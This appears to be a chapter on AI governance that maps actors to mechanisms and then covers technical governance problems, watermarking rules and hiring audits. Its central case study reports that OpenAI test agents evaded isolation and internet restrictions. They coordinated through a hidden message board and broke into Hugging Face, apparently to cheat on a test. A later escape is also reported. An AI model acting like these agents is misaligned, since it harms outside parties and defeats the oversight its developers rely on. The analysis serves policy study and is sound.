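| Deployers | EU ban on uses such as social scoring | Negligence claims | Report breaches of personal data (EU, UK) | Certified management of AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | Lose access for breaking a supplier's terms | Internal rules for staff |
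| National and state governments | Pass and enforce laws | Suits by Florida and California | California's summary of incidents, from 2027 | Tests by government institutes | Export controls | Ask companies for public promises |
| Standards bodies and auditors | Write European standards that support the AI Act | Claims over a careless audit | Publish findings | Write and check standards | Inspect stocks of chips (proposed) | Shared benchmarks |
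| International organisations | Council of Europe treaty on AI | — | OECD reporting scheme for developers | ITU standards | Track chips across borders (proposed) | OECD principles on AI |
| Civil society | Complain that a company broke the law | A non-profit's suit against OpenAI | Incident databases, whistleblowing | Safety ratings of companies | Divestment campaigns (proposed) | Open letters |

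The mechanisms in these cells differ greatly in strength. An export licence requirement can stop a shipment, while an open letter has no effect unless someone with power reads it. Apart from export controls, the inputs column consists mostly of proposals and private arrangements.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, without the internet. They got around both restrictions, used OpenAI's research software as a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's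 *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The order of events helps us decide who could have done what. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and later resumes testing |
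| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

#### Who could have prevented it?

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the breach. It ran the tests without many of the protections it gives its customers' models. In later tests of this kind with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for the original tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably flattering, because OpenAI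 improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation, and the version it had in July might have done worse.

Controlling inputs could also have helped, though not with the kind of controls governments use. The agents that drove the attack had used a very large amount of computing power on reasoning. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Limiting how long an agent could keep trying, or rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task, would have reduced the pressure to cheat. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely.

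SB 53 does not require an outside auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is running for Congress on his record, so he is not a neutral judge. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, which an annual audit could easily have missed. An auditor would have been much more likely to notice that OpenAI left its monitoring off during its most dangerous tests.

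Hugging Face could have prevented part of the damage, since the agents exploited flaws in its software as well. Ordinary security standards are the relevant mechanism for such flaws.

#### Who detected it?

Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, KQED reported. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

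OpenAI could have known sooner. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May, but that team couldn't stop the tests, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security problem, fixed the software and let the tests continue.

#### Who had to report it?

Perhaps nobody had to report the hack as an AI incident. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois define the same four categories of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably deceived their developer in this way, and outside such a test. A materially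 higher risk of catastrophe is harder to show, because stealing some test data is far less serious than mass death. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

This is a design fault because officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe until they know the details, which the report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safety measures. The Hugging Face incident meets all three tests. A wider duty would bring in more trivial reports, but they argue that the burden is bearable because current laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary.

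Hugging Face was in a different position. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says that British and EU duties to report breaches of personal data apply even when the attacker is not human. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, a victim may therefore have to notify the authorities before it can know whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test.

Most of the information eventually came out voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, on the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had requested the analysis but also set its limits, and METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, or 7 to 13 July according to Fortune, so either way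 it left out the warning signs in May.

#### Who has to answer for it?

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that was not a victim of the attack, then sued OpenAI under California's laws on unfair competition and unauthorized access to computers. OpenAI says the case has no basis.

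Suing over the attack on Hugging Face is difficult because no person decided to carry it out. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, notes that the main federal law on computer crime requires intent and suggests that a negligence claim may be a better fit. OpenAI chose to run powerful models with fewer safeguards, and a court could ask whether it was careful enough.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a considerable number of people. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

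California wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI, though a different count could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants an injunction, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the money.

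### Where the table breaks down

One actor can have several roles, which a table with one row per actor doesn't show. In the July incident, OpenAI had developed the models, ran the test and investigated its own part in what went wrong. It also chose the outside reviewers and set the terms of their review. Most mechanisms assume that one body checks another, so they weaken when the same company fills both roles. Governments have several roles as well. California, for example, writes the rules, receives the confidential reports and is now suing.

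The law can also put an actor in the wrong category. Many AI rules apply when a company releases a model, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* nevertheless says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Officials who make that mistake may seek a remedy under release rules that would not have applied.

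Some actors have no row. The agents got out through flaws in a software package made by another company, JFrog. JFrog is neither a chip supplier nor a cloud provider in the usual sense, and nobody would normally regard it as part of AI governance. One could add a row for software suppliers, but the next incident will probably involve a different kind of actor.

The columns also depend on one another. Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and SB 53 turned them into published documents with legal consequences, which outsiders can check. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released a new coding model (Fortune, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the complaint depends on his willingness to act. If any part of this chain is missing, the others lose much of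 their value. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break.

Disclosure and liability are connected in a similar way. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. If this is true, the legal investigation revealed about three times as many cases as voluntary disclosure had. Researchers relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed most of them, so the choice of mechanism also affects what researchers can study.

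A company's own rules can be hard to judge even when it publishes them. After the incident, OpenAI told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. California says in its complaint that an agent escaped its test environment again on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. The alert may not have been in the most severe category, but outsiders have no way to check, even with the published rule.

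A more basic objection is that people may be applying the table to the wrong problem. The law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the breach shows how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. If the incident was mainly a company running a dangerous test carelessly, negligence law and ordinary security standards may be enough. If it was mainly a new kind of behaviour by AI agents, governments need new duties to report and monitor it. OpenAI's account partly supports both readings. The agents cooperated in ways nobody had planned, but they could do so because OpenAI had left its monitors off and failed to follow up a warning from May. The carelessness is easier to fix, and fixing it doesn't require deciding what the agents' behaviour means.

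### Problems that fall between two actors

From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI had records that would have shown this, but didn't know to look. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) observes that the two companies had to combine their information to understand the whole event. This gap in information would have existed even if each company had done everything its row of the table required.

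Mengesha's proposal aims to close such gaps. A public authority would keep a collection of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans in advance to look for cases where everyone expected somebody else to act. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to carry out its plan could lose a bond. Mengesha takes the idea partly from other fields, such as international health, where rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even if they are not yet sure what they are dealing with.

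A simple plan would have been the most useful one for the July incident. A company that suspects an AI agent has attacked it would send the details to every major developer, and each developer would check its own records within a day. OpenAI might then have found its agents before Hugging Face went public. But few people were planning for a test at one AI company to turn into an attack on another. Developers also have reasons to resist, as Mengesha acknowledges, because a detailed plan limits their freedom later and mostly benefits other people. A registry that depended on their goodwill would have the same weakness as other voluntary commitments, so it would probably need a legal duty behind it.

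## Which governance problems need technical work?

Many governance mechanisms depend on technical abilities, some of which don't exist yet. For example, a law requiring every developer to search its own records after an attack would work only if the records existed and engineers could tell whose agents had done what. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel and colleagues, lists the gaps and suggests 101 questions for researchers, with a guide that points cryptographers, chip designers and other specialists to the questions that suit them.

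### Capacities and targets

The list has two dimensions, capacities and targets. A capacity is something people need to be able to do to govern AI, and a target is the part of an AI system they do it to. Four of the six capacities apply to each target separately, and the table gives one problem for each combination.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful items among trillions of words | Tell AI training from other work in a data centre | Test for dangerous abilities | Measure effects on society |
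| Access | Let auditors search training data without exposing private details | Give academics enough computing power | Let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it | Study users' conversations without identifying the users |
| Verification | Check which data went into a model | Check where a chip is | Check who trained a model | Check that the public is using the version an auditor tested |
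| Security | Stop users from extracting training data | Make chips that reveal tampering | Stop thieves from copying a model | Give help with hacking only to people entitled to it |

The other two capacities don't fit under any one target. Operationalisation means turning a principle or legal requirement into something engineers can measure or build. A rule that hiring software must be fair could become requirements for the training data, the model or the way employers use it, and part of the work is deciding which. Ecosystem monitoring means following the whole industry, including its risks, supply chains, and energy and water use. A forecast of what AI will do in two years needs facts about all four targets.

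Some of these problems are harder than they look. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, contains links to images rather than the images themselves. If its maintainers delete the links to illegal images, anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version to learn where those images are.

A trusted server can partly verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, provided that no other machine can answer in its place. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a nearby chip may also reply slowly when it is busy.

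Reuel and colleagues describe three ways technical work helps governance. It can identify a problem that needs attention, as when researchers who follow video generation see that convincing fakes are getting easier to make. It can inform a choice between policies. For example, a government deciding whether to approve models before release or punish harm afterwards needs to know how much testing before release can reveal. Technical work can also enhance the options by making it possible to enforce a rule that couldn't be enforced before.

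### Checking that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model for anyone to download, and tells a regulator that the model can't break into a company's network by itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, the regulator has good reason to check that claim. It has to do so before the release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The first step is assessment, in which testers let the model attack practice networks. A single success would disprove the claim, but failures are harder to interpret. If the model's true success rate is $p$, its chance of failing $n$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 attempts, this chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 1%. The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 1%, and at that rate, criminals who tried 10,000 times could expect nearly 100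 break-ins. In general, using the same 5% threshold, $n$ failures in a row can't rule out success rates below about $3/n$.

Even this overstates what the test shows, because the formula assumes that criminals would try the same things as the testers. A small change in the wording of a request can determine whether a model completes a task, and nobody can try every wording. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{94}$ possible strings of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe. Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a small neural network will never respond in a certain way, and they have used this approach to study the safety of networks that steer drones away from collisions. However, the methods quickly become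 too complex to use on frontier models.

Companies that cheat on AI tests usually want a high score and train the model on the answers, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities wants a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to test badly, with few attempts and poor tools. One way to check the test is to build a small model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the test detects it. But a test that works on a small model may miss an ability that only the largest models have.

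A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's tests needs outside testers, and what they can discover depends on their access. More access also creates more risk for the developer.

| Access | What it lets testers do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only ("black box") | Set tasks and look for ways around refusals | Imitations of the model, which attackers can use to plan attacks on the original |
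| Extra outputs, or further training through the developer's service ("grey box") | See how likely the model thought each word was, or train it to stop refusing | Leaks of technical details, such as the width of the model's internal layers, and loss of safeguards |
| The whole model ("white box") | Study its internal workings and retrain it freely | Theft of the model |

Black-box access isn't enough in this case, because a model that refuses to hack will fail the tests even if it knows how. Anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away, often with very little data, so the testers have to do the same before they start. They also need the developer to keep the version they tested available, because companies often replace models without notice and the testers may want to repeat a result.

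Verification checks whether the model the testers examined is the one the public gets. This is easy for a model that people download. The testers compute a hash of their copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file, and compare it with the hash of the published file.

Checking that a company still runs the system auditors tested is much harder when the model stays on the company's servers. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution that uses secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that keep their contents secret and can certify which program they are running. The developer loads the model and its filters into enclaves. Auditors test the system there, and the enclaves issue a certificate for a public register. Each answer a user later receives also comes with a certificate, and if it doesn't match the one in the register, the user knows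 the company has changed the system. Browsers already warn people about insecure websites in a similar way. But enclaves add a lot of computation, and companies may update their systems more often than auditors can test them.

However good the certificate, it shows only that this particular model failed those 300 attempts. It doesn't make the 300 attempts any more informative.

After testing, a conclusion that a model is safe can still depend on security. Suppose the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and claims only that it is safe with filters and monitoring in place. That claim holds only if nobody steals the model, since a thief could run it without those safeguards.

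Wide access makes a model easier to steal, because every outside team with a full copy is another place to steal it from. Enclaves might help with this too, by letting testers run their tests without seeing the unencrypted model. Nvidia built an enclave into its H100 chip, but Reuel and colleagues pointed out that independent researchers had done little to test it, and that earlier tests of enclaves on ordinary processors had found many weaknesses. A simpler solution is for testers to work in the developer's offices, on its machines. This keeps the model in the building but gives the developer more control over what the testers can see.

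Assessment is the weakest of the four steps. With enough money and cooperation, a regulator can give testers on-site access and fingerprint the model file, but repeated failures to elicit a capability still don't prove that the model lacks it. The regulator would do better to ask for a narrower claim, such as that ten skilled people with full access and a month to work couldn't get the model to break into a computer system. Testers could check that claim, but whether the model is safe enough to release is a political decision.

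### Watermarking, a demand that outran the method

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A European Commission (2026) study of how to mark text explains these qualities. An effective method can tell AI text from human text, and a robust one survives editing. A reliable method works consistently for different kinds of text and is hard to forge. If methods were interoperable, one approach to detection would work for every company's marks.

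When Reuel and colleagues published their list, they called such requirements "currently unrealizable". They cited a mathematical argument that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. Their verdict is too harsh if read literally, since the law requires only what is feasible. But many people expected watermarks to identify machine-made content dependably, and the verdict was fair for that expectation.

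#### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, and several words are often about equally good. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, a watermark uses a secret key to slightly bias these choices. In a simple version, the key divides the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the model is made more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can identify the watermark by counting the green words.

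Unmarked text of $T$ words should contain about $T/2$ green ones. If it contains $G$, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green words to 65%.

| Text | Green words | $z$ | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 130 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
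| 40 words, unedited | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |

Real systems are more elaborate but have the same two weaknesses. Short texts contain too little evidence, and rewriting dilutes it. Infostart adds that the pattern almost disappears if someone translates the text into English and back, or runs it through another model on their own computer. The method also depends on real choices of wording, so it is of little use for a quotation or a list of dates.

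Pictures and sound are easier to mark. A company can hide a signal in an image's pixels that survives cropping, resizing and screenshots. It can also attach a signed record of the image's origin to the file, but anyone can remove it.

A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced the content, unless someone forged the mark. It is no evidence that the content is false or misleading. A missing watermark shows very little, because the content could have come from a person, a model whose maker doesn't use watermarks, or someone who paraphrased a chatbot's output. It is unclear what a detector should report when a photographer has used AI to retouch a real photograph.

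#### The law in late 2026

Article 50 has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their content, so that duty now covers new and existing systems, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. China, South Korea, India and some American states are also making or enforcing rules on AI-generated content, according to The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

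The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and companies can choose to sign. The experts accepted that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies that sign must therefore generally mark images, sound and video with both a digitally signed record and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry an attached record, so it gets only the watermark. The experts acknowledged that watermarks in text may be less reliable, and they exempted very short texts, setting the limit at 200 tokens.

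Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July. Google signed but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Companies that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A lack of money may not excuse them, because the Commission's guidelines treat feasibility as an objective matter that doesn't depend on a company's resources, as another law firm, Covington, noted.

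It is harder to settle who will check whether the marks work. Until there are recognized benchmarks, companies that sign can show compliance with their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. These companies would be testing their own claims, like the developer in the earlier example.

Access to the detector is also a problem. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts, who PPC Land says include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Teachers aren't on its list, even though Infostart expects education to be one of the areas where ordinary users notice the biggest change. Without the detector, teachers can't use watermarks to check essays.

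The EU has therefore turned an unrealistic hope into a duty that companies can fulfil. The rule should help trace content from people who don't try to hide its origin. It will be least effective against serious disinformation campaigns, which were lawmakers' main worry, because the people running them can remove the watermark or use a model that doesn't add one.

### Work since the taxonomy appeared

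The Commission's study of text marking found that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but that their effectiveness, robustness and reliability all need to improve. The problem has not been solved, though there has been progress since Reuel and colleagues described it.

Ecosystem monitoring has advanced differently. Reuel and colleagues complained that public databases of AI incidents relied on news reports, which miss many incidents and often omit details such as which safeguards were in place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks that regulators and independent groups now use. It finds that they define, classify, monitor and report incidents differently, which limits what anyone can learn by combining the data. The paper proposes monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template.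 The template is useful only if companies fill it in, and the July attack showed that the law may not require them to.

Researchers have also found a way around one of the access problems. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues knew of no AI company that had made its users' conversations widely available for study, even in a form that protected privacy. The AI Observatory at Harvard instead used conversations that volunteers had shared, but these volunteers may use AI differently from other people.

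The same laboratory has worked on threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a harm could occur. Its report on how the first major act of terrorism using AI might happen includes two scenarios and nine predictions, according to the Belfer Center. The predictions are useful because readers can later check them to judge how good the threat model was.

The uses of computing power that matter have also changed. The compute problems in the original list mostly concern training, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an enormous amount of computing power while running. If developers can make a model much more capable by letting it think for longer, a regulator that looks only at training will underestimate its capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) offers a taxonomy of how feasible it is to govern models while they are running.

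Some of the new work consists of more lists, including the one on incidents and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Lists help newcomers find a topic, but a regulator with a deadline needs methods that someone has already tried.

### Can technical tools hide political choices?

Critics of "techno-solutionism" object to treating social and political problems as if engineers could fix them. One danger is that a technical decision settles a political question without anyone noticing.

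A council might ask for fair software to detect benefit fraud. Suppose 20 of the 100 claimants in group A are cheating, and 10 of the 100 in group B. The software flags 40 people in group A and 20 in group B, including every cheat. Half of the people it flags in each group are guilty, so by that measure it treats the groups equally. But it also flags 20 of the 80 honest people in group A, or 25%, and only 10 of the 90 in group B, or 11%. The engineers could make these two rates equal, but in general they would have to give up equality on the first measure. Choosing between the measures means deciding who should be harmed by the software's mistakes, and the council may not realize that it has left this decision to its engineers.

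Setting the threshold for a watermark detector involves a similar choice. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 50, a university that checks 1,000 honest essays will accuse about 20 innocent students. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more cheating. Statisticians can calculate both error rates, but they have no special authority to say which error matters more.

The other danger is surveillance. Chips that report their location or what they are running could help governments enforce a treaty, but could also let them monitor companies, universities or dissidents who are using the chips legally.

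Reuel and colleagues raise both dangers themselves. They say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that many problems, such as giving countries affected by AI a say in international decisions, need mainly non-technical solutions. They also don't claim that all the tools are feasible. On surveillance, they suggest that careful design can limit a regulator's powers. For example, a chip could produce evidence only when its owner chooses to prove something, and nobody could monitor it remotely. They argue that progress on the technical problems would still make governance more robust overall.

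The American controls of October 2022 on chip exports to China are the best support for their reply, because they show what governments do without better tools. The controls relied on technical limits on performance. Nvidia then sold the A800, a chip that met the limits but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until the rules changed a year later. The controls also covered a broad range of chips, including ones for harmless uses. This crude policy was just as political as a more precise one would have been, and a better way of identifying the chips that matter might have made it more effective and less harmful to other buyers.

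The reply is weaker on surveillance. Even if a design allows only voluntary proofs, a government can make the proof a condition of buying chips, and engineers can't prevent that. Reuel and colleagues also exclude governments' use of AI from their list. That is reasonable in an already long paper, but it leaves the list with tools for watching companies and very little about watching the governments that would use them. Legislators and courts would have to limit how governments use these tools, preferably before the chips are in use.

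## How much do the disciplines work together?

An engineer can design a chip that proves what it is running, but it is a lawyer's job to decide when a government may demand that proof and a political scientist's job to predict whether a rival state would accept it. The disciplines in AI governance also disagree about what counts as a result.

| Discipline | What it contributes | What it typically accepts as a result |
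|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Tests, tools and proofs of what is technically possible | A score on a benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) |
| Law | What existing rules require and how to draft new ones | A doctrinal argument, which interprets statutes and past cases in a way a court could adopt |
| Political science | Why governments, companies and voters support or resist a rule | A causal estimate or a comparison of cases |
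| Economics | Who pays, who gains and how incentives change | A causal estimate or a mathematical model |
| Philosophy | What terms such as "fair" mean and which goals are worth having | An argument whose premises survive objections |
| Sociology of technology | How people build and use systems in practice | A case study based on interviews, documents or observation |

Researchers often borrow methods from other disciplines. Bostrom is a philosopher, but the model of the AI race he developed with Armstrong and Shulman uses game theory, which is more typical of economics.

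### Do audits work?

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much the answer depends on the discipline. Since July 2023, employers who rely on certain software to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get a yearly independent audit of it for bias by race and sex, and publish a summary.

A computer scientist would start by measuring the bias. The audits report an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects, divided by the same share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem.

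Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find. They cite an earlier collection in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, which makes the software look fair. But the audits often lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that this missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose 40 more women applied in the example above without stating their sex, and only 5 advanced. The true rate for women would be 50 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.71.

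A lawyer would ask what the law requires. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the software. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may have had no software that it covered. Lawyers also care how an auditor obtained the evidence. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) argues that audits using real users' data are more useful for prosecution than those using invented data, but need more care.

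Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) took a sociological approach in *Auditing Work*, interviewing 17 experts and practitioners. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. Industry lobbying had also narrowed the law's definition of covered software until most companies considered theirs exempt. These findings help explain why Wright and colleagues found so few reports, though 17 interviews can't establish how common each problem is.

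Economists and political scientists would want to know whether the law made hiring fairer, which means estimating what would have happened without it. They could send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, then compare New York with a similar city before and after July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with such résumés. Social scientists call these experiments audits too, and *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) warns that audits of algorithms often differ from them in goals and methods. None of the New York studies above estimates the law's effect on hiring.

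A philosopher might ask whether equal selection rates are the right goal, since measures of fairness can conflict, as they did with the council's fraud software.

These answers can all be true, because the published ratios can look good and employers can obey the law while applicants are no better protected. New York's State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a similar gap in audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, where an audit can satisfy the standard without achieving what its creators wanted. But *AI auditing* (2024) credits Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software that no law required, with meaningful improvements to systems already in use. Policymakers who ask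 whether audits work should specify which audits they mean and what those audits are supposed to achieve.

### Who writes papers with whom?

Direct evidence on how often these disciplines collaborate on AI governance is hard to find. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which analyses publications in the Web of Science database, reports growing interdisciplinary interest, with notable contributions from multidisciplinary journals. But these journals can publish researchers from different disciplines who haven't worked together.

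There is better evidence on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three cover ethics, fairness or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

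Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. They classified papers with a score of 1 as pure safety, those with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They classified each author in the same way by combining the scores of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
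|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 (18.3%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-written a paper. They report that 83.1% of these links were within one community. According to their abstract, 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, so cross-field work depends on a few people.

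### How far can we trust these figures?

Some ties would be within one community even if nobody cared about the difference. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors chose co-authors at random, the share of same-group ties would be

$$\frac{1233 \times 1232 + 1003 \times 1002}{2236 \times 2235} \approx 0.51$$

If researchers had chosen collaborators at random, about 49% of ties would have been between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller found 17%, so if the labels are right, researchers collaborated across groups about a third as often as chance would predict.

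The 83.1% figure is harder to interpret because some authors were mixed, meaning they had published on both safety and ethics. According to Roytburg and Miller, 73.5% of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 cross-group ties, this implies about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 same-group ties make up 83.1% of the total of 591, with no ties to mixed authors counted separately. The calculation therefore either left those ties out or assigned the mixed authors to one side. The first would ignore 51% of the authors, including the ones most likely to work across the divide, and the second would treat people who had published on both subjects as specialists in one.

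The labels are also a problem. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, it counts towards both of their scores, so at least one of them becomes mixed. Under the published rule, the two pure groups therefore could not have any ties between them, and the result would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller presumably used a looser rule for the network, such as sorting authors by the side they lean towards. The random benchmark would hardly change (a 60–40 split gives 52%), but it is unclear which authors the 83.1% covers.

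The claim about bridges is much weaker. The detailed results, which cover authors rather than papers, show that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So almost all of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

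The two groups are also closer than the paper's term "schism" suggests. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

The results also depend on the keywords, which define the groups. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, though a paper on how a model reaches its decisions might use either word. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, so a paper on regulating catastrophic risks could count as mixed. The language model didn't correct this, since it only removed irrelevant papers.

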